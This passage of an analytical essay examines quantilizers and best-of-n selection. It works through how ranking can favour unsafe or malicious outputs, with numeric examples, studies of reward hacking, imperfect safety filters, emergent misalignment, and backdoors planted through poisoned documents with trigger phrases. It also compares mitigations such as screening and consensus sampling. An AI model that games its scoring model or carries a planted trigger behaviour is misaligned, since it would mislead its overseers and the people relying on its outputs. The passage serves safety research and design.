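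Theory had suggested a different order, because pinball is the only one of the three games where the quantilizer has a useful guarantee. The guarantee is useful there because the hidden part of the reward can never be positive. But a guarantee against disaster doesn't ensure an improvement, and a strict cutoff leaves a network few games to learn from. The top 10% of 380 pinball games is 38 games, and the top 1% is about four. In Hopper, people who leaned forward also tended to play better, so the highest-scoring games were better examples.

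Carey chose these scores because they are easy to exploit, and the demonstrators were presumably just trying to play well. The experiments therefore test how quantilizers perform when the score is bad, and provide little evidence about the effect of malicious demonstrators.

### When more draws make things worse

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example of best-of-*n* with five possible outputs. It is an exact calculation with invented numbers and involves no language model:

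| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Best-of-*n* returns output c when all *n* draws are c or worse and at least one is c. The probability that every draw is c or worse is 0.96^*n*, and the probability that every draw is a or b is 0.80^*n*, so the probability of returning c is 0.96^*n* − 0.80^*n*. The same reasoning gives the probabilities of the other outputs.

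A single draw has an average true value of 0.31. The average rises to 0.68 with eight draws, because the method usually selects output c. With 100 draws it falls to 0.29, slightly worse than no selection, and it approaches 0.10 as the number of draws grows. Output e, which is one in 200 outputs in the base distribution, is selected 39% of the time with 100 draws.

A quantilizer with *q* = 20% would keep c, d and e and get an average true value of 0.79, higher than best-of-*n* reaches for any *n* in this example. But with *q* = 1% it would get only 0.25, because it would choose d and e equally often.

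Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under common conditions true value changes direction at most once as *n* grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If the score in the five-output example overrates the common output *a* instead of the rare ones, more draws make the result worse from the start.

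Real language models can also show this rise and fall. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small model answer school maths problems and used a second model to score the answers. Best-of-*n* accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 draws. On a harder set of reasoning problems outside maths, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The scoring model seemed to give high scores to long, detailed answers whether or not they were correct.

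### A few unsafe outputs pass the filter

Developers often filter out unsafe outputs before ranking the rest. Wachi and colleagues study what happens when the filter is imperfect. They separate two sources of risk. *Contamination* is the unsafe outputs that pass the filter, and *amplification* is the extra weight that ranking gives them. If the unsafe outputs are the malicious ones, contamination corresponds to the malicious share, *p*, and amplification to enrichment.

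Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe output. Best-of-*n* then picks an unsafe output whenever it draws one. The chance of this is at least 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% would pick an unsafe output every time.

With enough draws, the highest-scoring output is almost certain to be unsafe if the unsafe outputs have a heavier upper tail of scores than the safe ones, even if some unsafe outputs score lower than safe ones. More precisely, this happens if a threshold can rise with the number of draws so that the expected number of safe outputs above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe outputs above it grows without limit. The unsafe group's tail only has to be heavier than the safe group's, so both groups' scores can follow bell curves, as long as the unsafe group's has the larger spread.

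Wachi and colleagues simulate a system that selects the highest-scoring output that passes a safety filter. Of all outputs, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The unsafe outputs that pass score much lower on average than the safe ones (0.2 compared with 0.8), but their scores have five times the spread. With one draw, an output that passes has about a 2% chance of being unsafe. With 8,192 draws, the selected output has a 99.96% chance of being unsafe. When both groups have the same spread, unsafe outputs are no longer selected by 32 draws.

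In this simulation, a quantilizer that kept the top 1% of the outputs that passed would pick an unsafe one about 34% of the time, regardless of how many outputs it drew. That rate is far lower than 99.96% but still about 14 times the contamination rate.

A filter that is accurate on average offers little protection against rare unsafe outputs that score highly. In one example that Wachi and colleagues construct, the filter and the scoring model can both have arbitrarily small average errors, yet an unsafe choice becomes almost certain with enough draws. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores everything else, a system that draws about 3,000 outputs has a 95% chance of choosing an unsafe one.

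### Two scoring models, opposite results

The same paper tests the idea on a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers took 714 prompts from collections designed to get harmful answers, and had the model write 256 responses to each. One AI model then filtered the responses for safety, another scored those that passed, and a third judged whether the winner was actually unsafe. The table shows how often it was, leaving out cases where no response passed the filter:

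| Filter and scoring model | One draw | 256 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard and Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard and Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma and Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The first two rows use the same responses and the same filter, so the difference must come from the scoring model. An unsafe response can be selected because no safe response passed the filter, or because it outscored the safe ones that did. With 256 draws and Llama Guard, the first happened 1.6% of the time with either scoring model, and the second happened 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. Unsafe responses had the heavier upper tail of scores under Beaver, while safe responses had it under Skywork.

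Enrichment is about 1.5 with Beaver and about 0.75 with Skywork, both far below the maximum of 11 that was possible with 9.1% of the starting responses unsafe. This is encouraging for a designer who has to rely on an imperfect score, although 256 draws may be too few to show what happens among the very highest-scoring responses.

The 9.1% isn't a useful estimate of how often language models misbehave, because every prompt was an attempt to get a harmful answer. A model that explains how to commit a crime because someone asked also isn't necessarily acting like a person who wants to commit one. An AI model judged the answers, so some of the verdicts were probably wrong.

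Results from simulated robots are similarly mixed. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 possible movements at a time and used a physics simulator to predict which would be safe and useful. They then introduced errors into the simulator's predictions. In one test, the system considered only movements that the simulator predicted were safe. It still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had five options, and in 161 when it had 75. Because the simulator had predicted that these movements were all safe, no rule based on its predictions could have excluded them.

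On average, selection still reduced safety violations. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, the robot broke a safety rule in 10.3% of attempts without selection and in 9.1% when it chose from 75 options. With an accurate simulator, the figure was 4.5%. In some tasks, selection increased violations. When the robot had to place a banana, for example, the violation rate rose from 40% to 80% as the number of options increased from five to 50, though each figure comes from only ten attempts.

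### What limits on selection can achieve

One response is to limit how far the selected outputs can move from the base distribution. Wachi and colleagues measure this distance with a number, *C*, which is the average factor by which the chosen output has become more likely. With no selection, *C* is 1. For a quantilizer it is 1/*q*. If a fraction κ of the outputs that pass the filter are unsafe, they prove that the unsafe share after selection differs from κ by at most

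√((*C* − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)).

This limit doesn't depend on the number of draws, so it prevents the near-certain failure that best-of-*n* can produce. But when *C* is 1, the unsafe share is exactly κ. If a pension fund's auditors approve 1,000 plans and five are fraudulent, choosing one of them at random still gives a 0.5% chance of fraud. To reduce that chance, the fund would need better auditors or a score that ranks the fraudulent plans low.

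The limit is also looser than a quantilizer's cap. When κ is 1% and *C* is 10, the limit allows an unsafe share of up to 31%. A quantilizer with *q* = 10% has the same *C*, but its unsafe share can't exceed 10%.

Wachi and colleagues also tested a selection method that penalizes a high *C* and caps extreme scores. In their simulation, it kept the unsafe share at about 2% regardless of how many outputs it drew. But with the Skywork scoring model, it chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-*n*. Skywork tended to rank unsafe responses below the best safe ones, so following its ranking less closely led the method to choose more unsafe responses.

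Khattar and colleagues tried a softer form of selection, which favours high-scoring movements but, like a quantilizer, doesn't always take the best one. When the simulator inaccurately modelled how strongly the robot's arm would respond, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2% for one kind of error and from 9.5% to 7.2% for the other. These figures probably overstate the benefit slightly, because they come from the best of four settings in each case. The researchers found no single setting that worked best for every kind of error.

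Another approach is to lower the scores of unfamiliar outputs. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict how the scoring model would represent typical answers internally. When the network predicted badly, the answer was probably unusual, so they subtracted a penalty from its score. At 512 draws, accuracy on the school maths problems was 81.1% with the penalty and 71.5% without it. In one case, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from first to 996th out of 1,000.

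On the harder problems, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the scoring model's scores. With 512 draws, familiarity alone gave 22.1% accuracy on the non-maths problems, compared with 11.0% for the combination.

Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety, but they measured only whether answers were correct. The method should catch a fraudulent plan that looks strange, but it would probably miss one that copies the best honest plan and adds a small monthly fee, because nearly everything in such a plan is familiar.

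### Malicious characters in language models

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes using a language model as the base distribution. The share of malicious actions in that distribution would then depend on what the model has learned. Its training text includes the words of real and fictional villains, so it can very likely imitate them.

Research published in 2025 suggests that language models can imitate malicious people, and that this ability is fairly general. Studies of *emergent misalignment* further trained language models on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers looked inside the models for the cause and found *persona features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a kind of character. Strengthening a pattern linked to villainous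 characters made a model's answers more malicious, and weakening it made them less so. A likely explanation is that models learn to represent malicious characters from ordinary text, and that a little extra training can make a model act like one.

These experiments don't measure how often an unmodified model acts maliciously, because the researchers changed the models to produce the behaviour. Suppose that one model proposes embezzlement in one of every 100 investment plans and another in one of every million. Both might write a convincing embezzler on request and turn malicious after training on bad examples. In the worst case, where embezzlement plans score highest, sampling with *q* = 1% would select embezzlement every time from the first model and one time in 10,000 from the second.

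Someone could also deliberately plant malicious behaviour in a model. In another 2025 experiment, a few hundred doctored documents were enough to give a model a hidden response to a trigger phrase, and the number needed barely changed with the model's size. The response was harmless gibberish, but a criminal who could do the same with investment advice might make a model recommend a worthless company whenever the trigger appeared. The malicious share of outputs could then be close to 100% for prompts with the phrase and close to zero for all others, so a designer who tested only ordinary prompts would miss the problem.

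A model's choices may also depend on one another. A model that has learned to continue text should tend to continue a dishonest document dishonestly. If it has already added a fake supplier to the accounts, it may be more likely to approve the supplier's invoice than a model that starts with honest books. To find out how often this happens, the designer would have to run the model on whole tasks in the setting where it will be used and examine its actions before any ranking.

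## Estimating the weight, and what screening changes

Nobody has measured the malicious share and the enrichment for the people a designer would imitate. But the evidence from advisers, teachers and AI systems is enough to estimate roughly how often the pension fund's quantilizer would choose a malicious plan. Suppose each plan covers a year's work and the fund keeps the top 1% of plans.

### Three estimates

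| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of plans, *p* | 0.05% | 0.6% | 2% | Measured, but in other groups |
| Enrichment | 0.5 | 3 | 15 | Assumed, except that the high figure comes from school data |
| *q* | 1% | 1% | 1% | The designer's choice |
| Malicious share of selected plans | 0.025% | 1.8% | 30% | Calculated |
| Average harm of selected malicious plans, relative to all malicious plans | 1 | 2 | 5 | Assumed |
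| Expected harm from malice, relative to the base distribution | 0.5 | 6 | 75 | Calculated |

The low case counts only fraud. About 0.6% of American financial advisers get a new misconduct entry each year, and 8% of the entries that give a reason cite fraud, so about 0.05% of working years include a recorded fraud. A correlation of −0.1 between malice and performance would produce an enrichment of 0.5 if both followed bell curves.

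The middle case counts every misconduct entry as malicious. This wrongly includes negligence, but the records also leave out misconduct that clients never noticed, and the two errors partly cancel. The enrichment of 3 is based on the assumption that malicious plans score somewhat worse on average but vary more. It is higher than the 0.75 and 1.5 that Wachi and colleagues' results imply for a language model's unsafe answers.

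The high case models the planners on Chicago's teachers. Cheating occurred in up to about 2% of classes on a given test, and it appears to have occurred in at least 30% of the classes with gains in the top 1%. This is the only human example here with estimates of both the overall rate and the rate among top performers for the same people.

If the fund chooses one plan a year, it would pick a malicious one about once every 4,000 years in the low case, once every 56 years in the middle case and once every three years in the high case.

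Within the table, the malicious share and the enrichment matter about equally. Starting from the middle case, changing only the malicious share gives results from 0.15% to 6%, and changing only the enrichment gives results from 0.3% to 9%. But the enrichment could fall outside the table's range. If malicious planners hide their thefts inside copies of the best honest plans, the enrichment could approach 100, and 60% of selected plans would be malicious. If malicious planners are all incompetent, it could be zero. The fund would therefore learn more by finding out how well malicious plans score than by counting malicious planners more accurately.

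### What a good test would do

The fund could also try to keep malicious planners out. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are malicious, and a test catches 80% of malicious people and wrongly rejects 10% of others. It rejects eight of the ten malicious applicants and 99 of the 990 others, so two of the remaining 893 are malicious. If malicious people always submit malicious plans and nobody else does, the malicious share of plans falls from 1% to about 0.22%. In the worst case, the malicious share of the top 1% of plans falls from 100% to about 22%.

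Of the 107 people the test rejects, 99 are honest. Rejecting them is a serious injustice if the fund is hiring, but it matters less if the fund only wants plans for an AI system to imitate, because the fund can collect more plans from other people.

The test lowers the ratio of malicious to honest people by a factor of 4.5. If their errors were independent, three tests of the same quality would lower the malicious share to 0.011% and reject 27% of honest applicants. But someone who can charm one interviewer can probably charm another, so the second and third tests would help less than calculated.

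It also matters which malicious people pass. Suppose eight of the ten are clumsy and write poor plans, while the other two are skilled and write plans that reach the top ten. Before screening, malicious people account for 20% of the top 1%. If the test catches the eight clumsy ones but misses the two skilled ones, the top 1% of the remaining 893 plans is about nine plans, and the malicious share of those rises slightly to 22%. The test has cut the malicious share of the whole pool by more than three-quarters, but the selected plans are no safer.

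### How accurate real tests are

Employers have long used written *integrity tests* to identify applicants who are likely to steal or misbehave. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a review for the US Congress, gives examples of the questions. Some are plainly about honesty, such as whether taking small items home from work is stealing. Others have a disguised purpose, such as how often the applicant blushes. Employers mostly gave the tests to applicants for less-skilled jobs, such as shop clerks, so the results may not apply to fund managers.

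In three studies, between 18% and 29% of the employees who were later fired for cause had passed the test. Two of these studies also reported the share of other employees who had failed it, which was 22% in one and 29% in the other. If the fund's test matched the best of these figures, it would lower a malicious share of 1% to 0.23%, or to 0.41% if it matched the worst.

Studies of theft found that between 73% and 97% of the people who failed the test were never caught stealing. Even a fairly good test can produce figures this high, because most of the people it rejects are honest when dishonesty is rare, as the example of the 1,000 applicants shows. Test publishers also point out that much theft goes undetected, so some of those people may have stolen.

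The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the research was too weak to show whether integrity tests can predict dishonesty, partly because people working for test publishers had done most of it. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1991), in *Integrity Testing*, objected that the office's review could mislead businesses and lawmakers about the proper role of the tests. *"Integrity Testing" for Personnel Selection* (1993) argued instead that the tests wrongly flag too many honest people, even on assumptions that favor them.

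Later reviews combined many more studies but still disagreed. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) used 665 results and estimated a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) analysed 104 studies that met stricter standards and found a correlation of 0.15 with job performance. The correlation was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in others. The same researchers' reply to critics, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), reports that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their criteria.

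For the pension fund, misconduct matters more than performance. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct at work. It was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when the evidence came from employers' records and 0.11 when it came from other people's reports. The true figure could be higher than 0.15, because records omit undetected misconduct, and lower than 0.42, because someone who admits to bad behaviour on the test will probably admit to it in the survey too.

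Suppose test scores and misconduct both follow bell curves, and the fund rejects the 10% of applicants with the worst scores. With a correlation of 0.15, it would catch only about 19% of the worst-behaved 1%, and the malicious share would fall from 1% to 0.9%. With a correlation of 0.32, it would catch about a third of them, and the share would fall to roughly 0.75%. Catching 80%, as in the example, would require a correlation of about 0.7.

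*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a report version of the 1993 research, also finds that the tests predict disruptive behaviour in general better than they predict theft, so they may be weakest where the fund most needs them.

### Faking and clean records

The evidence on how well applicants fake these tests is mostly indirect. The report version of the 1993 research warns that studies that measure test scores and behaviour at the same time may overstate how well the tests predict misconduct among applicants. One possible reason is that applicants have more to gain by lying. The gap between the correlations for self-reports and employers' records could also come from dishonest people giving false answers, but there are other explanations.

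The tests can reward lying. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that a thief who lies about past thefts on one test, then repents and answers truthfully on the next, might get a lower score the second time. Such a test might also favour Housman and Minor's toxic workers, who tended to call themselves strict about rules.

Faking answers could undo much of the benefit of a good test. If half of the malicious applicants the fund's test would have caught know which answers to give, the test catches only 40% of malicious applicants. The malicious share of those who pass is then 0.67% instead of 0.22%.

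A background check is harder to fake, but it finds only people who already have a record. In Sweden, 40% of violent convictions were the person's first, and most American doctors with a paid malpractice claim had no other paid claim in the previous five years. A careful embezzler is probably even less likely than these doctors to have a record.

### Counting clean demonstrations

The fund could inspect the plans instead of judging the planners. But finding no malicious plans in a sample doesn't show that there are none in the population. Cook (2010) explains in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* that if something hasn't happened in *n* observations, its probability is probably less than 3/*n*.

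To derive the rule, suppose the malicious share is *p* and each plan is an independent draw. The chance that all *n* plans are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean plans, the upper bound on the malicious share is therefore 1%. If the fund keeps the top 1% of plans, wants at most 1% of those to be malicious, and has to assume that all malicious plans score at the top, the malicious share in the base distribution must be below 0.01%. Establishing that bound takes about 30,000 clean plans. If inspectors find one malicious plan, the fund needs to inspect about 47,000 in total to reach the same bound.

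The bound also assumes that the plans are independent. If 1,000 planners write 30 plans each, and malicious planners always write malicious plans, the sample gives only 1,000 independent observations. The bound is then 0.3%, and malicious plans could make up as much as 30% of the selected plans.

Inspectors also have to recognise malice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the side effects of medical treatments, recommends the same rule but warns researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm and for how long. If the fund's inspectors notice only half of the malicious plans, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and the fund needs to inspect 60,000 plans. If they never notice plans that copy an honest plan and add a small monthly fee, more inspections won't help against those.

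The fund can reduce the work by ranking the 30,000 plans and inspecting only the top 300. If none of those 300 is malicious, the malicious share of the top 1% is probably below 1%, however common malicious plans are lower in the ranking. The fund still has to collect all 30,000 plans, but it no longer has to assume the worst about how malicious plans score.

This check applies only to the score and cutoff the fund used. It provides little evidence about the top 0.1%, which contains about 30 of the inspected plans. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves a similar limit for best-of-*n* sampling. However many draws a developer has tested, there is another possible relation between score and true value that differs only among the very highest-scoring outputs. It would have given almost the same test results, but under it best-of-*n* sampling becomes no better than random choice as *n* grows. Even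 a tiny share of outputs with sufficiently heavy-tailed errors can eventually have this effect if the errors are unrelated to true value, and making the share smaller only delays it.

### Other measures and their costs

The fund has several alternatives to better screening. The table starts from a malicious share of 1% and assumes that malicious plans score as high as possible and that malicious planners write nothing else:

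| Measure | Worst-case malicious share of selected plans | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 1% | 100% | None |
| Keep the top 10% instead | 10% | Lower-scoring plans |
| Screen planners with the 80% test, keep the top 1% | 22% | Rejects 10% of honest people |
| Imitate one screened person | 0.22%, but every plan if the screening failed | A narrow range of plans |
| Require two of three planners to agree, keep the top 1% | 3% | Often no answer, and few original plans |
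| Skip the top 1%, draw from the next 1% | 100% | Loses the best plans |

Raising *q* is the simplest measure, and it protects against honest mistakes as well as malice. If scores follow a bell curve, moving from the top 1% to the top 10% lowers the average score of the selected plans from 2.67 to 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the fund loses about a third of its gain from ranking. In the middle case, the same change would reduce the malicious share of selected plans from 1.8% to about 0.7%. A larger *q* also takes less computing power, because a system must generate about 1/*q* plans for every one it uses. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether a small *q* is worth the extra computing power and suggests that developers would get more from a larger model.

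#### One person at a time

If the system imitates a single person, all the plans it ranks come from that person, so ranking can't favour a malicious person's plan over an honest person's. If the person either always or never acts maliciously, the chance of a malicious plan stays at 0.22% after screening, rather than rising to as much as 22%. But ranking can still favour the rare dishonest plan of someone who is usually honest.

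The fund could keep some variety by picking a planner at random each year and ranking only that person's plans. This would lower the average score, because the system could still choose the planner's best plans but could no longer choose the best planners.

#### Agreement among several planners

Requiring agreement works well when malicious people are rare and don't conspire. If the fund picks three planners at random from a population in which 1% are malicious, the chance that at least two are malicious is about 0.03%. With five planners, the chance that at least three are malicious is about 0.001%, well below the 0.01% the fund needs.

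Kalai, Kalai and Zamir turn this idea into an algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025). The designer has *k* sources, such as AI models of different planners, and hopes that at least *s* of them are safe without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm:

1. picks a source at random and draws an output from it
2. finds the probability that each of the *k* sources gives to this output
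3. accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these figures divided by the average of all *k*

If it accepts nothing in *R* rounds, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average chance for the *s* safest sources, however the other sources behave.

For example, suppose two honest planners would each propose a particular embezzlement plan 0.01% of the time, and a malicious planner would propose it 10% of the time. The algorithm draws this plan in 3.34% of rounds but accepts it only 0.3% of the time it is drawn, so the chance of choosing it in any round is 0.01%, the same as if an honest planner were choosing. Over ten rounds, the chance is at most 0.1%. If the fund then ranks the accepted plans and keeps the top 1%, selection can again multiply the remaining risk.

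This method could even catch a plan that copies an honest one but adds a hidden fee. Honest planners would almost never propose paying that particular company, so the plan would have a very low probability of coming from them, even if no inspector saw anything wrong with it.

The main drawback is that the sources have to overlap. Over ten rounds, the algorithm fails to answer about 0.1% of the time if it accepts half of its draws, but about 90% of the time if it accepts 1% of them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Two honest planners will rarely write the same ten-page plan, although they might often agree on what share of the money to put into bonds. The method also discards brilliant ideas that only one planner would have because, in the paper's words, "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". It also doesn't protect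 against a mistake that most of the planners share.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that is meant to keep giving answers, some possibly risky, as long as fewer than half of the models are unsafe. It is also designed to withstand unsafe models that collude.

#### Skipping the very top

People who learn about quantilizers often suggest discarding the highest-scoring actions too, for example by sampling only actions between the 90th and 99th percentiles. If the worst actions are extreme ones that exploit a flaw in the score, they should be concentrated at the top, and the system would lose little by skipping them.

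The Chicago school data fit this argument. The 1% of classes with the most suspicious answers make up 21.4% of the classes in the top 1% by gain. The published shares for the top 5% and top 10% imply that they make up about 5.8% of the next 4% and 1.7% of the 5% after that. A school system that chose from the next 4% instead of the whole top 5% would therefore pick these classes less often (about 5.8% of the time rather than 8.9%), but still at nearly six times their share of all classes.

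The usual objection to skipping the top-scoring actions is that lower bands may contain actions that are just as bad. Taylor's guarantee covers the case where all the hidden harm is in the band the system keeps. Sampling only from the 90th to the 99th percentile makes each action in that band about 11 times as likely as in the base distribution, compared with ten times for the whole top 10%. The guarantee therefore gets slightly weaker, and the average score falls. Skipping the top helps only if the designer has some reason to think the danger is there and knows roughly where it begins.

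Malicious people can also evade the cutoff. If planners learn that the fund ignores the top 1% of plans, a thief only has to make his plan slightly less profitable.
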